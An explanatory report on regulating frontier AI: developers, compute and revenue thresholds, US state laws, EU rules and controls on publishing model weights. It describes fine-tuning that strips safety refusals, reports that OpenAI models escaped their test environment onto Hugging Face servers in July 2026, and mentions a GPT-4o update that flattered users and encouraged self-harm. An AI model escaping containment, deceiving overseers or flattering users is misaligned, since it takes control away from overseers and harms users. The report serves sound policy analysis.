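# Where to regulate frontier AI: developers and model weights, or downstream services and platforms

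## The companies between a trained model and a harm, and where law can act on them

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A few companies train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and far more build them into chatbots, office software and programs that act on a customer's behalf. Governments that want to limit harm from these models must choose which companies to regulate. Some lawmakers would regulate the companies that train the models, and the decision to publish a model for anyone to download. Others would leave training and publication unregulated and instead regulate the businesses that run models for customers, harmful uses, and the social networks where fake accounts and harmful content spread.

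US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, and almost 150 became law, according to *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide for policymakers from the Institute for Law & AI (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). Journalists tend to call all of these bills "AI legislation", though they deal with problems as different as deepfakes, biased decision software and AI systems that escape human control.

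### Hosted and open-weight models

Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model's output is good. The weights fit in a file, and anyone who has that file and enough hardware can run the model without its developer's help.

A hosted model stays on computers that one company owns or rents, and customers send it text and get text back over the internet. ChatGPT works this way. An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download, run and modify, as with Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the gpt-oss models that OpenAI released in August 2025. The gap in ability between the two kinds is small. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open ones on prominent benchmarks.

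*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer that hosts its own model can do after launch: monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, detect anomalies, investigate abuse, revoke a customer's access, update the safeguards, or discontinue the model. Once someone downloads the weights, the developer loses all of these powers over that copy.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI releases in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI cannot recall copies of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a public repository for model files.

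A repository can still delist a model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats that as a real barrier to casual wrongdoers. Determined ones can find a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes some partial substitutes for monitoring how people use the model. A developer can embed identifying marks in the model or its output, though these are harder to maintain once users control the software. It can also study how people abuse its own hosted models and infer that similar abuse is happening where it cannot observe it.

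Safeguards also differ between hosted services and private copies. Hosted services often run a filter, a separate program that blocks dangerous requests and answers. A person running a private copy can leave the filter off. Refusals that the developer trained into the weights are harder to remove, but fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can remove them. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make removing them difficult.

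Hosting a model does not guarantee that it is safe. Users get around its refusals with carefully worded prompts, and customers can abuse the fine-tuning services that some hosts sell. Publishing weights gives up central control, but it can also help safety research. Outside researchers could do independent safety work on a near-frontier model because the Chinese company DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1.

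### An invented case, from training to fraud

Suppose a developer trains a capable chat model that refuses to help with scams, and publishes the weights. Someone working under a pseudonym fine-tunes it until it stops refusing and uploads the altered version to a repository. An inference provider, a company that runs models and sells access to their output, adds this version to its catalogue. A small software firm buys access for a marketing tool that lets one customer operate hundreds of social-media accounts at once. A fraud ring subscribes and uses 2,000 accounts on a social network to pose as friendly strangers, chat with people for weeks and steer them to a fake investment site. Most victims lose a few hundred dollars, and some lose their savings.

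The **developer** knows the model better than anyone. It chose the training data, ran the tests, and could have delayed or withheld the weights. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, OpenAI tested gpt-oss before release by fine-tuning it to perform malicious tasks, and went ahead after concluding that the fine-tuned version was not substantially more dangerous than models people already had. After release, the developer can no longer see how the model is used, so in the invented case it never learns that the fraud ring exists.

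A **repository** holds the file, the uploader's description of it and a count of downloads. It can scan uploads, ask uploaders where a model came from, restrict access, or take the file down. After downloading the file, people use it on other machines.

Only the **modifier** knows exactly what it changed in a model. Most modifications are harmless, such as adapting a model to a language its developer neglected, but removing refusals is also common. Transformer reports hundreds of "abliterated" versions of gpt-oss, meaning copies stripped of the tendency to refuse, and Casper and colleagues refer to thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned to disable safeguards. Modifiers often work in sequence and in different countries, which makes it hard to tell who introduced a dangerous change.

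The **inference provider** can regain much of the lost control. Even if the weights are open, this company runs them on its own machines, so it can log requests and cut off a customer. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of a 2024 workshop, likewise says that hosts that run models for users can monitor use much as application makers can. They can also check who their customers are. *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that such customer identification was first designed for a few large clients renting computers for long training jobs, whereas inference involves many small, often automated requests. Monitoring is also harder in the fraud case, because the provider's customer is the software firm and the traffic therefore looks like ordinary marketing.

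A **deployer** is a company that builds a model into a product or uses it in its own work. It knows which customer runs which accounts and could cap the number of accounts, require proof of identity or require a person to approve messages. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that deployers work where the harm occurs but are often smaller and less technically able than developers. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, adds that a small business may lack the access or the power to fix a fault that began further up the supply chain, and needs a way to report it to the supplier that can.

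A **platform**, here the social network, has no contact with the model. It runs the accounts and can see when they registered, how they sign in, whom they write to, and which of them people report. It can suspend accounts, and its records help investigators later. Curl and Rozenshtein note that it usually cannot tell whether a person or a program is writing.

The last party is the **user**, in this case the fraud ring, which knows the whole scheme and could end it at any time. It is also the hardest for a court to reach, because it can hide behind anonymous accounts and foreign servers.

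The ring can shorten this chain. It could run the altered model itself on rented or purchased hardware, without an inference provider. It could also replace the marketing tool with a modest amount of programming. *Beyond Training* concludes that rules that reach only the large cloud companies will miss open-weight models running elsewhere. The ring still needs a platform to reach its victims, although it can move from one network to another.

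Hosted models also shorten the chain by putting several roles inside one company. OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT, runs them and sells the product, so a regulator can question one firm that has most of the facts. When the weights are open, each company has only some of them.

### Before the harm or after it

An advance rule is a duty that applies before any harm occurs, such as testing a model before release or checking a customer's identity. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it occurs. The two partly overlap, because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it.

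Curl and Rozenshtein argue that the choice between advance rules and liability depends on the kind of harm. Advance rules are most useful when the damage is irreversible or comes too fast for a response, as with an attack on a power grid. But lawmakers have to predict the harm, and they may forbid too much because the technology has so many uses. Liability lets courts learn from what happened, but victims bear the loss in the meantime and then need the money and patience to sue. A person who lost $300 to a fake account will not hire a lawyer, even if ten thousand others lost the same amount. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) predicts that a long chain of companies will make lawsuits slower and more expensive, because the parties will have to disentangle who modified what.

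Someone also has to decide which company should pay damages. A common answer in law is the least-cost avoider, the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, but people disagree about who that is. In Curl and Rozenshtein's example, a chatbot gives false medical information. The developer could have trained it to be more careful, the deployer could have added warnings, the platform that spread the text could have labelled it, and the reader could have checked it.

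Brookings' *A typology of the machine learning value chain*, published while the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act, describes two ways for legislators to allocate duties. They can put the duties on the last company in the chain and let it pass them back to its suppliers by contract, or they can define each kind of company and give each its own duties. The EU made considerable use of the second approach. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the EU's Act distinguishes between providers of general-purpose models, providers of systems built on them, and deployers of those systems. The paper also notes that software suppliers have sometimes used contracts to make customers responsible for managing risks they had no practical control over.

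### Why rules near the source are blunt and rules near the harm need monitoring

Curl and Rozenshtein divide the route from computer chip to injury into seven stages and weigh the case for acting at each. The table gives one example per stage.

| Where a rule acts | Example | Main attraction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designers and makers | Export controls | Few firms to watch, and chips are easy to count | Medical research suffers along with weapons work |
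| Cloud computing companies | Customer identification | They already meter use and can cut it off at once | Customers can move to providers abroad |
| Data suppliers | Consent for biometric data | Privacy law already exists to build on | Developers can use offshore sources |
| Model developers | Testing before release | Catches flaws that every product built on the model would inherit | Nobody has a settled measure of "safe enough" |
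| Deployers | Incident reports | Harm is visible in its setting, and sector agencies know the field | Agencies leave gaps and overlap |
| Platforms | Labels on AI-made content | Last chance to intercept the harm | Enormous volume |
| End users | Penalties for fake intimate images | The person who chose the act answers for it | Usually comes too late |

The map has no separate stage for repositories, modifiers or independent inference providers. But Partnership on AI lists modifiers and hosting services separately, and says people often overlook them.

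Under the guide's general principle, where to regulate depends on context. A company near the start of the route supplies something with many uses and does not know which one a given buyer has in mind, so a rule there has to restrict the capability for everyone. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that the skill that produces a phishing email also produces honest advertising copy. This hardly matters for a few harms, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever the circumstances, so restricting the ability to make them gives up little. The fraud case is at the other extreme. Most of what the fake accounts write is small talk, and a model that could not write it would be useless as a chat model. Whether the messages are part of a crime depends on who sends them, from how many accounts, and where the conversation leads.

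Deployers and platforms can know those things, so a rule addressed to them can target fraud without restricting ordinary conversation. But such a rule requires monitoring, and Curl and Rozenshtein list three drawbacks: monitoring is hard at scale, it may require concentrating activity in fewer hands, and it leaves enforcement to companies that may lack the money or motive to do it well. They cite a Meta report of hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram in a single quarter. A screening system that errs once in 100,000 decisions would make a million mistakes on 100 billion items.

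Precise targeting also helps little when the law can't reach the wrongdoer. Against foreign or anonymous actors, Curl and Rozenshtein see more value in controls on chips and cloud computing, where a few identifiable firms hold something that everyone else needs. They count only chips, cloud computing and data as upstream, which puts the developer downstream. In the dispute over open weights, people usually call the developer upstream too. The principle holds under either definition, because it depends on how much a company knows about the eventual use.

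### The two positions, and one between them

The best-known advocate of rules for developers is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which sells access to hosted models. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares frontier models to aircraft. He proposes that qualified outsiders test every model above a set amount of training computation for four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three), and that the government be able to block a model that fails. In a statement published by Anthropic in July, he wrote that open-weight models potentially carry a higher risk than closed ones because guardrails and monitoring are very hard to apply to them and nobody can withdraw them. He denied wanting a ban, called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and asked for the same mandatory tests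 for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. These proposals rest on the premise that the developer's choices largely determine the danger. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether someone can misuse a system for an attack depends on the safeguards its developers put in place and how they test those safeguards.

Opponents would let models circulate freely and apply the law to what people do with them. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that had more than 270 signatories by early August, including Meta, Google and OpenAI, concedes that developers cannot control weights after release and that altered versions are hard to trace. It still rejects prohibition and "premature restrictions", and calls for protections that respond to demonstrated harms. It argues that defenders need models as strong as the attackers'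 and that outside scrutiny by many people uncovers more flaws. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that domestic rules penalising open models would favour closed ones and give other countries the lead in open models. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is among the critics who see a risk of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies from competitors, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Curl and Rozenshtein cite, argue on theoretical grounds that safety is not a property of a model, because the harm in an output depends on its context.

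Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source website software Drupal, supports open weights but also wants regulation. In *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert (2026) notes that open weights split up decisions that a hosted service keeps together, and argues that each company should answer for the decisions it controls. His model is the Drupal project, which is responsible for how it handles a security hole in its code but not for a fraudulent website that somebody builds with that code. Responsibility for road safety is divided in a similar way. Manufacturers certify that cars meet a standard, drivers pass a test, and in many US states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who then hurts someone.

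For AI, Buytaert would make developers responsible for testing and release decisions, distributors for the origin and integrity of files, product builders for permissions and deployment, and users for deliberate misuse. He particularly emphasizes the product builder. A model can write a command that deletes a database, but whether the command runs depends on the permissions people gave the surrounding software. His list does not name inference providers or social networks.

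He would let a government block a release only on clear evidence that publishing the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than it already is with closed models and other available tools, and that blocking it would reduce the danger rather than just move access to another country or channel. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition, though he expected one eventually would. By catastrophic he means mass casualties or something comparably systemic. He explicitly excludes ordinary fraud, so a scheme like the one with the 2,000 fake accounts would never justify blocking a release.

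## Rules for the companies that train frontier models

Even Buytaert, who would almost never let a government block a release, wants developers to be held accountable for how they test their models. A law that does this has to distinguish frontier developers from the many other companies and hobbyists who train models, and a company needs to know before it starts a training run whether the law will apply. Legislators have mostly relied on the amount of computation used to train a model and the company's revenue.

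### Counting operations

A training-compute threshold is a legal trigger set by the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual American threshold is 10^26 operations. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second would need almost 8,000 years to reach that total, and 30,000 such chips would need a little over three months. People often mistake the total for a speed. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), for example, describes 10^26 as operations per second. The error doesn't affect the paper's argument, which is the best-developed case against using the number at all.

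President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, used a threshold of 10^26 training operations to decide which developers had to report to the federal government. California's legislature borrowed the figure for SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of frontier models. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Bullock et al., 2024) traces how the bill's definition changed. The May 2024 version covered any model that was trained with more than 10^26 operations or was likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that many. After critics complained that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators dropped the performance test and added a cost requirement, so the final text covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million.

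In 2024 the new $100 million condition made no difference, because any training run above 10^26 operations already cost more than that. It would have made a large difference as chips got cheaper, by exempting ordinary models that passed 10^26 operations for less money. The May version had instead aimed to cover cheap, efficient models trained with fewer operations than the threshold. A state agency could have changed the number of operations from 2027, but changing the $100 million would have required a new statute.

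California's SB 1047 would have required developers to write safety plans and to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose failure led to such a harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public false security, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill's requirements did not depend on whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. California's next attempt, a year later, dropped the duty of care but kept the training compute threshold of 10^26 operations.

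The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold ten times lower, 10^25 operations, to help identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which carry heavier duties. According to the law firm Steptoe, a model falls into this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that they do once training passes the threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel. It considers factors such as test results, the training data and the number of users. A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the condition, or after learning that it will. The Commission may also designate a model it was not notified about, according to the text of Article 52 reproduced by Hannes Snellman, another law firm.

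One reason to regulate models by the number of operations used to train them is that, as Bullock and colleagues point out, a company can estimate the figure before training starts and an outsider can check it afterwards. Few other properties of a model can be both estimated and checked this way. But the law aims to reduce risk, and computation is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

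Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the link between computation and capability was already weakening when Newsom vetoed the bill. That month, OpenAI released o1, a model that does much of its computing when it answers a question instead of during training. A smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold and still beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. A company can also run hundreds of small models together on one task, and a threshold for single models won't cover the combination.

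They add that the total computation used to train a model is getting harder to define. When legislators first proposed these thresholds, the common view was that about 99 per cent of it went into one initial phase, in which the model learns to predict text. By mid-2025 industry observers estimated that later phases made up 10 to 20 per cent of the total and expected the share to grow. In those phases, developers use models to generate practice material for other models, and it is unclear whether that computation should count. Training runs also crash and restart from a saved copy, so some work is done twice. If states count these cases differently, a model could qualify as a frontier model in one state but not in another, and companies would have a reason to choose the accounting that keeps them just under the threshold.

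California's later law counts the computing power used in the original training run and in any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material changes the developer makes afterwards. It leaves open whether to count computing power used to generate training data or in failed runs.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think it would be premature to drop the proxies and instead regulate any model that shows dangerous abilities. Experts disagree about which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them, and finding that out is a large part of what regulation is for. The rule would also give companies a good reason not to test their models for dangerous abilities, since they would come under the law only if they found some.

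The flaws of a compute threshold matter more when the law places heavier burdens on the companies it covers. If the law only requires companies to publish a document, those wrongly included lose some staff time. If it lets an official stop a release, a company wrongly included might lose a year's work, and a model wrongly excluded might do the damage the law was meant to prevent.

### Counting money

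Whether an entity-based rule applies depends on facts about the company instead of facts about one model. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording that would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They call the figure illustrative and say legislators could vary it or count only spending on computing.

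Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with American law on banks and drugs. Regulators approve drugs one by one, since a pill doesn't normally become riskier because of something the manufacturer does later. A bank's products can suddenly become dangerous if its internal controls fail, so regulators supervise the bank. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI companies resemble banks, because they keep altering their systems and a fault in one system can spread to the others. The set of companies at the frontier also changes more slowly than the models do, and a legislator with no technical training can keep track of it.

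A company could try to avoid the rules by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long experience of treating companies under common control as one, and that with five to ten American firms in the field, such a split would be easy to notice.

California, New York and Illinois all regulate developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and reserve the heavier duties for those whose gross revenue, including affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. No state has adopted a pure spending test, though New York came close. According to the legal-news site Mondaq, the version its legislature first passed applied to companies that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. Legislators later replaced the spending threshold with California's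 revenue figure.

Three invented companies show what these choices do. Assume that each sells its models in all three states and in the EU.

**BigCo** has $8 billion in revenue, spends $6 billion a year on AI research, and used 5 × 10^26 operations and $400 million of computing to train its largest model. **NewCo** has rich investors and almost no customers. Its revenue is $30 million, its research budget is $1.4 billion, and its only model took 2 × 10^26 operations and $150 million of computing. **LeanCo** earns $700 million from business software and spends $250 million on AI research. Its best model took 6 × 10^24 operations, but it finds security holes in software about as well as the frontier models of a year ago.

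| Trigger | BigCo | NewCo | LeanCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final version: 10^26 operations and $100 million | Caught | Caught | Escapes |
| EU presumption: 10^25 operations | Caught | Caught | Escapes, unless the Commission designates the model |
| New York as first passed: a frontier model and $100 million of computing | Caught | Caught | Escapes |
| California, New York and Illinois now: 10^26 operations, then $500 million in revenue | Full duties | Light duties | Escapes |
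| Ball and Ramakrishnan's example: $1 billion on research | Caught | Caught | Escapes |

Revenue is a poor guide to what is happening in a company's laboratory, because a company like NewCo can spend billions on training before it sells anything. A test based on research spending would cover NewCo in its first year. Revenue is still a fair guide to whether a company can afford lawyers and auditors.

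LeanCo is the harder case. Its $700 million in revenue doesn't matter in the three states, because the revenue test applies only to companies that have already passed 10^26. The May 2024 draft of SB 1047 might have covered it through a performance test that legislators later removed. Today only the Commission can reach it, by designating its model, and the Commission would have to notice the model first. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that if dangerous abilities spread to companies well behind the frontier, entity-based regulation will still be necessary but may not be enough. They have no very good answer for the rest, though they suggest investing heavily in the defences of critical infrastructure. California's statute similarly acknowledges that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

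### What the laws require

Three states now have laws for frontier developers. California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it has applied since January 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she objected that the original imposed broad duties without enough detail. The rewrite follows California's text closely. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

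All three laws deal with "catastrophic risk" and define it in nearly the same words. The definition covers a single incident in which a frontier model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of conduct: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The romance-style fraud with 2,000 fake accounts falls well outside this definition because people direct it and the losses are far too small.

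*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), as archived by AGORA, mainly requires companies to publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model has catastrophic capabilities, what it does if so, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. When it releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its assessments of internal use.

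Those duties fall on companies like BigCo. A frontier developer below the revenue line, like NewCo, has far fewer. When it releases a model, it must publish basic facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses, and it must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. It must also report critical safety incidents, and it may not punish safety staff who report dangers to the authorities. But the section on civil penalties covers only large frontier developers, so the state cannot use it to fine NewCo for violating these duties. The New York and Illinois laws have the same gap.

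The statutes treat open-weight and hosted models the same way. Each defines deployment as making a model available for use, modification or copying, which covers both posting the weights to a public repository and selling access.

New York's version, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, shortens the deadline for reporting incidents and creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to administer the law. Large frontier developers must keep a current disclosure statement on file with the office to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. The office cannot refuse a company because its model is unsafe, so the requirement does not work as a safety licence. The office can, however, add reporting requirements without new legislation.

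Illinois added an outside audit requirement. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted documents, and the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes a draft of SB 53 that would have required audits from 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow, but the enacted text does not require them.

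| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, systemic-risk models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits a year later | Duties 2 August 2025; fines 2 August 2026 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after reasonable belief | 72 hours after reasonable belief | Without undue delay |
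| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year | Notice within two weeks |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 | No |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per repeat violation | $1 million, then $3 million per repeat violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In all three states, the deadline drops to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois also charge a large developer $1,000 for each day it operates without its disclosure statement.

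According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, developers of every general-purpose model must produce technical documentation, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of training content, and give information to companies that build on their models. For systemic-risk models, developers must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, and report incidents. A separate test determines when someone who modifies a model takes on its developer's duties. The duties applied a year before the fines, which became available on 2 August 2026 according to RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance publisher.

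The EU can fine developers far more than New York can. For a developer with $20 billion in worldwide turnover, the EU's maximum under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 101* would be $600 million, while a first violation in New York would cost at most $1 million, or 0.005 per cent of turnover. Several violations could add up, but a company of that size can treat an American fine as a routine expense. The state laws depend much more on publicity and on what the reports reveal.

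They also depend on promises that the company writes for itself. A state can fine BigCo for breaking its own framework, so a precise framework creates more legal risk than a vague one. The Illinois audit doesn't remove this incentive to be vague, because the auditor is only asked to check whether the company has complied with the law and kept its promises, not whether the promises were good enough or the model is safe.

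Still, the three laws probably have effects beyond the states that passed them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard, since developers of frontier models will operate in these states too. It is too early to measure what the laws have achieved. Starting on 1 January 2027, California must publish anonymised summaries of incident reports. New York follows in 2028 and Illinois in 2029.

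### Dangers that arise before there is a customer

The best reason to regulate developers is that some things can go wrong while a model is still inside the company. Rules for downstream services can't help at that stage, because no inference provider is there to check identities, no deployer to limit permissions and no platform to suspend accounts.

In July 2026, OpenAI models left the environment where the company was testing them and reached servers belonging to Hugging Face, the model repository. Only OpenAI could have contained the models beforehand. Hugging Face could defend its servers, but it had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. A law on selling or using AI products, however strict, would not have governed those tests.

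Ball and Ramakrishnan had listed other internal dangers a year earlier. A foreign government could steal a research secret and use it to train powerful models. An employee could sabotage a laboratory's safety systems. A company could use a powerful model in the financial markets for its own profit without releasing it. It could also connect a capable agent that lacks knowledge of biological weapons to a weaker model that has it, creating a risk that neither poses alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry most about a company using a model with hidden faults to build its successors or monitor the company's security, because those faults could then spread through everything it makes.

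Several of these examples have little to do with any one model's properties, which is why Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to regulate the company. The state laws partly do this. Whether they apply depends in part on a fact about a model, but the frameworks they require must also cover internal use, theft of weights and the company's governance. Ball and Ramakrishnan had described such a mixture as a possible intermediate step.

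The state laws' incident-reporting rules, though, cover the July event poorly. A loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring also counts, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour. A model could therefore leave its test environment and enter another company's computers without hurting anyone, and the developer might owe the state no incident report. The risk could still appear in a quarterly summary of internal use, but the state receives that in confidence and perhaps months later. A duty to report near misses would close this gap without any new power to block models.

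A regulator also has few independent ways to learn what happens inside a laboratory. To help with this, California's law protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel that sends monthly updates to the person who complained. The law's special protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who notices something wrong has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

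### Is the developer the right target?

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that safety is not a property of a model counts against relying on tests before release. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept much of it and draw a different conclusion. They agree that safety usually belongs to the systems and processes around a model. But at the frontier, they argue, the same few companies build and control most of those systems, so the law should supervise the companies. (They are much cooler about rules on particular uses, which they expect to burden far more businesses.)

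Their reply works well for a hosted model, because the developer still controls the surrounding system, but less well once the weights are public. A rule for developers can still govern training, testing and the decision to publish, but after publication the developer has no continuing process for a regulator to supervise. The argument from context is also weakest for internal dangers, such as a model escaping during a test, because the relevant context is then the developer's own laboratory.

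Another complaint is that compliance favours large firms, because a new reporting duty is a much greater burden for a company with two lawyers than for one with a hundred. This complaint has some merit. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. The law therefore made them write down roughly what they were already doing, while a newcomer would have to start from scratch.

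The state laws, however, place very little burden on newcomers. A start-up that trains its models with fewer than 10^26 operations has no duties under them. NewCo, whose model is above that threshold, can meet most of its routine duties with a web page. The full set of duties applies only after a company has had a year with more than $500 million in revenue, when it can afford an auditor. Ball and Ramakrishnan make the same point in favour of high spending thresholds, which exempt small companies and let scarce regulators concentrate on the few that matter.

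The complaint is stronger against laws that make a company wait for permission. A three-month delay would annoy a large company that has other models to sell, but it could be fatal to a new company that has only one model and spends more than $100 million a month. The argument in Washington has now moved roughly to laws of this kind.

### The proposals in Congress

No federal statute yet sets safety duties for frontier developers, although the government has acted in other ways, such as through the export directive that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026. As of 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

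The revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would involve the government most directly in AI development. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

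Approval before release would not by itself have helped in the July incident, because the models got out during testing. Evaluators inside the company might have spotted weak containment beforehand. Liability for unintended actions would give the developer a financial reason to strengthen containment, and a company in Hugging Face's position a claim for any damage.

Anthropic has been promoting an AI safety bill. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026, and The Next Web described the reaction in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one then before Congress. It would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a demanding standard when experts can't yet measure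 the technology's dangers reliably. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

Six weeks later, Amodei asked for considerably more in his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. It also proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture".

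The waiting period is the most unusual of these ideas because it regulates what a company does with its own model on its own computers, even if the company has no customers for the model and hasn't published its weights. But a law would have to define "much stronger". As with SB 1047, the drafters would have no agreed measure of capability, and the easiest substitute would be a count of operations.

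## Controls on releasing and exporting model weights

Nobody can recall published weights, so rules on open-weight models are designed to apply before publication or, failing that, to limit who may legally hold or run the weights afterwards.

### Five controls, before and after publication

Testing before release measures what a model can do while its developer can still withhold it. Evaluators can test a hosted model together with its filters, but for an open-weight model they also need to test a version fine-tuned to stop refusing, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, because somebody will soon make one. Testing prevents a dangerous release only if someone has the power and the will to act on a bad result.

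In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps, for example from a hosted service to vetted researchers who receive the weights, then to everyone. The Chinese company Moonshot AI did something similar in July 2026, when it offered its Kimi K3 model as a hosted service about ten days before the date it had set for publishing the weights. Outsiders could test K3 during that time, and Moonshot could still have changed its plans. Giving weights to a vetted group risks a leak. In 2023 Meta sent the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release in which developers must demonstrate safety before they open a model further.

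Licensing makes it illegal to publish model weights without the government's permission. An export licence is narrower. It permits the holder to send a controlled item abroad or, in some cases, to give it to a foreigner within the country. A ban on a foreign model forbids people in one country from using a model that a company in another country has released.

| Control | Before the weights are public | After copies exist |
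|---|---|---|
| Testing | Finds dangerous abilities while the developer can still hold back | Helps defenders prepare |
| Staged release | Lets the developer stop at an earlier step | Nothing |
| Licensing | Blocks publication by developers within the law's reach | Penalties for repositories and hosts, but private copies keep working |
| Export licence | Keeps secret weights from foreign buyers | Almost nothing, since foreigners can download the file |
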